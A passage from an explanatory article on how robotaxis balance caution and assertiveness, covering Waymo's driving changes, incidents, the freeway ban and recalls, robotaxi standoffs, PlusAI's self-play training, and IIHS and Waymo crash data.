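In an interview broadcast by WRVO (2025), Bindley said that a Waymo used to always let the other driver go when both arrived at a four-way stop together, but that a Waymo that arrives first now goes first. This should make it harder for drivers to exploit the cars, as some people did with cautious cars in experiments, because they can no longer be sure that a Waymo will wait.

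Some passengers noticed the benefit. One woman, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now finds they get around as well as an Uber driver. EVMagz also cites passengers who noticed less hesitation.

Others found the cars too pushy. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Human drivers do both, but changing lanes without signalling gives the drivers behind less warning, so assertive driving is not always more predictable.

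Waymo has not said how much waiting the changes saved, and some robotaxis still hesitate. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained that hesitation kept the car from moving at all. One avoided robotaxis in heavy traffic for fear of getting stuck.

A left turn in Phoenix on 7 March 2026 shows how creeping forward can go wrong. In a passenger's video, described in Motor1's *Arizona Woman Tries Waymo For The First Time*, the Waymo inched into the nearest lane of oncoming traffic and stopped, so several drivers had to brake. It then pushed across the remaining lanes while its passengers screamed. Waymo acknowledged the incident and said it was investigating, according to Autoblog's *Waymo Robotaxi Tries to Cross 8 Lanes* (2026).

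In the opening roundabout example, the waiting car could roll forward safely because it was still outside the circle and could stop. The Phoenix car was already in the lane when it stopped, so the oncoming drivers had to brake. The vans in Chandler had made the opposite mistake at the same kind of turn. A single video can't show whether the 2025 changes contributed to the Phoenix car's behavior.

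### Rules against holding up traffic

Ludwick told Bindley that road rules sometimes conflict. For example, a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. When a stopped delivery truck blocks the lane, a person would drive around it, and Waymo's cars now do too.

Several sets of traffic rules prohibit needless obstruction. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, bars drivers from impeding others by travelling abnormally slowly without proper cause. In the United States, where traffic law is mostly set by the states, section 22400 of California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers from blocking the normal movement of traffic by stopping or driving too slowly, unless safety or the law requires it. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive without reasonable consideration for others, and guidance for prosecutors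 lists unnecessarily slow driving and braking without good cause as examples.

These rules apply most clearly to a car that stops in a moving lane for no reason. They are much harder to apply to a car that waits at a roundabout for a ten-second gap, because its manufacturer can argue that the wait was for safety. A court would have to decide how much safety margin is reasonable, and none of the three texts gives a number.

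Enforcement has also lagged. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and spoke to an operator through its speaker, but Bindley reports that they couldn't cite a car without a driver. California's Assembly Bill 1777, in force since July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law gives companies a stronger reason to avoid illegal manoeuvres, but it will discourage needless waiting only if police treat that as a violation too.

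### Little evidence from merges and roundabouts

Most of this evidence comes from four-way stops and left turns, because that is where robotaxis have driven most. Brown points out that four-way intersections are typical of American cities, while Europe more often has roundabouts. There appear to be no published figures on how long robotaxis wait to enter a roundabout. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* excluded intersections where one road has priority, so it does not cover ordinary roundabouts.

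A four-way stop is an imperfect substitute for a roundabout, because every driver has to stop at a four-way stop, whereas drivers circulating in a busy roundabout don't have to stop for anyone. Each driver at a four-way stop therefore gets a turn eventually, and a car that hesitates usually loses only its place in the order. Better evidence may come from Madrid, where Waymo is preparing to launch, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026).

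The robotaxi freeway incidents that drew attention had causes other than merging, so they provide little evidence about it. In April 2024, six Waymos blocked an on-ramp in San Francisco, and drivers had to get out and move traffic cones to pass them, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*. The cars had stalled before they had to merge with anyone.

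On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered lanes closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Woodard (2026) describes a video of that attempt, from San Francisco, in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. In this police manoeuvre, called a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears the road ahead for a crew to remove debris or deal with an accident (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

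Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. A week later it paused freeway rides nationwide, and it then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they were recalled for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

The ban is therefore weak evidence about ordinary merging. The cars' mistake was to keep going where a person would have held back, which is the opposite of waiting too long. But the ban does show a risk in making cars more assertive, because a car that sensibly drives around a slow delivery truck may also drive around a patrol car that is clearing the road, which is dangerous.

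### Standoffs between robotaxis

Robotaxis increasingly have to negotiate with each other. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox in each other's way. Herger (2026) remarks in *First Robotaxi Triell* that developers trained these cars to deal with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

In Austin a few days later, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab. The Cybercab couldn't back out because a second Waymo had come up behind it. Alvarez attributes this account to the Cybercab's passenger and doesn't report how long the standoff lasted or who ended it.

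Cars from the same company can also get stuck. California Insider describes a November 2024 video in which two Waymos were waiting behind a van in San Francisco when a third, coming the other way, stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth got stuck behind it. The outlet quotes an explanation that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion in tight spaces.

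Both standoffs were harder to resolve than the two-car game in the Tartu section. The third Waymo in San Francisco could not back up until the fourth did, and the fourth had only another Waymo in front of it. A car that only checks for a clear path ahead would not reverse to make room. Human drivers resolve such standoffs by waving, honking or getting out to talk.

Self-play should help most when all the cars come from one company. It offers no practice with another company's cars, which may have learned a different convention about who goes first. If both cars stop out of caution, each can wait indefinitely for the other.

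Encounters between two robotaxis will also become common much faster than robotaxis themselves. If robotaxis are 1% of the cars in a city and mix evenly with the rest, about one encounter in 10,000 is between two of them. At 5%, it is one in 400. The real rate is probably higher, because robotaxis gather in the same busy districts. Tesla alone had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by late October 2026, according to Alvarez.

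### Practising difficult merges in simulated traffic

Most companies disclose little about how they train for such encounters, but the self-driving truck developer PlusAI published an account in March 2026. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulator in which AI agents drive trucks and cars on highways, each pursuing its own goals. PlusAI trains SuperDrive, the system that drives its trucks, on the resulting lane changes, merges and near misses, together with data from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving.

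PlusAI says its agents learned to let others merge and to wait for a clearer gap because doing so worked, not because it programmed them to be polite. Once the traffic looks natural, the developers make it harder, for example by telling 60% of the agents to change lanes at the same time. If 5% would otherwise be changing lanes at a given moment, and they decided independently, two neighbouring vehicles would both do so 0.25% of the time. The instruction raises this to 36%, which is 144 times as often, so SuperDrive gets far more practice with conflicts that are rare on the road.

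The company says one graphics processor can simulate millions of miles of driving in an hour. Gigaflow simulated about half a million, but its agents drove in towns at an average of about 19 km/h, and highway traffic is several times faster. As in Mobileye's design, a separate safety layer checks the learned system's proposed paths before the truck follows one.

PlusAI's account contains no merging times, crash rates or comparison with a truck trained without self-play. A long truck needs a larger gap than a car and accelerates more slowly, so it depends even more on other drivers making room. Only road data could show whether self-play has taught SuperDrive to get human drivers to make that room.

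### The crash record

The best data on robotaxis carrying passengers are on crashes. Waymo analysed 271 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometres) through June 2026 and compared its cars' injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

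The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar result with older data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains why it is difficult to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, while self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. Companies also don't have to disclose how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does.

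The researchers started with crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% qualified, including 64 crashes in which a Waymo was driving without a human behind the wheel.

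Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Through June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271 million |
| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
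| Other result | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes |

The method depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. If many drivers leave even these crashes unreported, the human rate is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger. The advantage also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though Waymo had driven relatively little there.

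In January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The IIHS study makes that harder to argue for Waymo's injury crashes in the cities it covers. The question remains open for other companies because nobody outside them knows how many miles their cars have driven.

### Whether caution or skill explains it

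A low crash rate could mean that Waymo's cars handle other drivers well, or that they avoid difficult situations by waiting. It could also have nothing to do with other drivers, since people can be drunk, drowsy or distracted, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers, and those crashes, such as hitting a wall or a tree, usually don't involve negotiating with another driver.

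A fleet's overall injury crash rate doesn't show how well it enters traffic. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a given distance, ten of them while merging or entering a roundabout. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would have 18 over the same distance. Those 18 could include ten entry crashes, which would make the fleet no better than people at entering traffic. They could also include none, either because the fleet judges gaps perfectly or because it waits until the road is empty.

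Waymo's shift to more assertive driving is a rough test of whether caution explains its whole crash record. If it did, the record should have worsened after the shift. The cars have driven nearly four-fifths of the 271 million miles since January 2025, as an earlier Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles through that month, according to The Autopian. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and by September 2026 the figure was 95%.

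Waymo's cars have not become visibly more dangerous since they began driving more assertively, which suggests that much of their earlier hesitation was unnecessary. But Waymo also entered new cities and improved its software in other ways during this time, so a fall in other crashes could hide a rise in crashes at merges. To separate these effects, Waymo would have to publish crashes and waiting times by type of manoeuvre, before and after the change.

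### Being struck from behind

If hesitation causes crashes, many of them should be rear-end collisions, in which a driver expects the car in front to go and runs into it. PlusAI argues that cautious drivers get hit this way because they act unexpectedly, even though they obey the law. The IIHS summary gives no separate figure for such crashes. The closest evidence comes from the journalist Kai Williams, who examined 45 serious Waymo crashes. Many were not the company's fault and often resulted from other drivers' errors, according to the Smart Driving Cars podcast. Those errors could include running into a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly, but they could equally be speeding or running a red light.

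Both IIHS and Waymo count every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. The roughly 185 injury crashes in Waymo's analysis therefore already include any in which someone hit a hesitating Waymo from behind. That total is 82% below the human figure, regardless of how many of the crashes happened that way.

Neither count is likely to include crashes that a robotaxi causes without being hit. If a car had rear-ended one of the drivers who braked for the Waymo in Phoenix, the crash would have been between two human drivers and might not have been counted as a Waymo crash.
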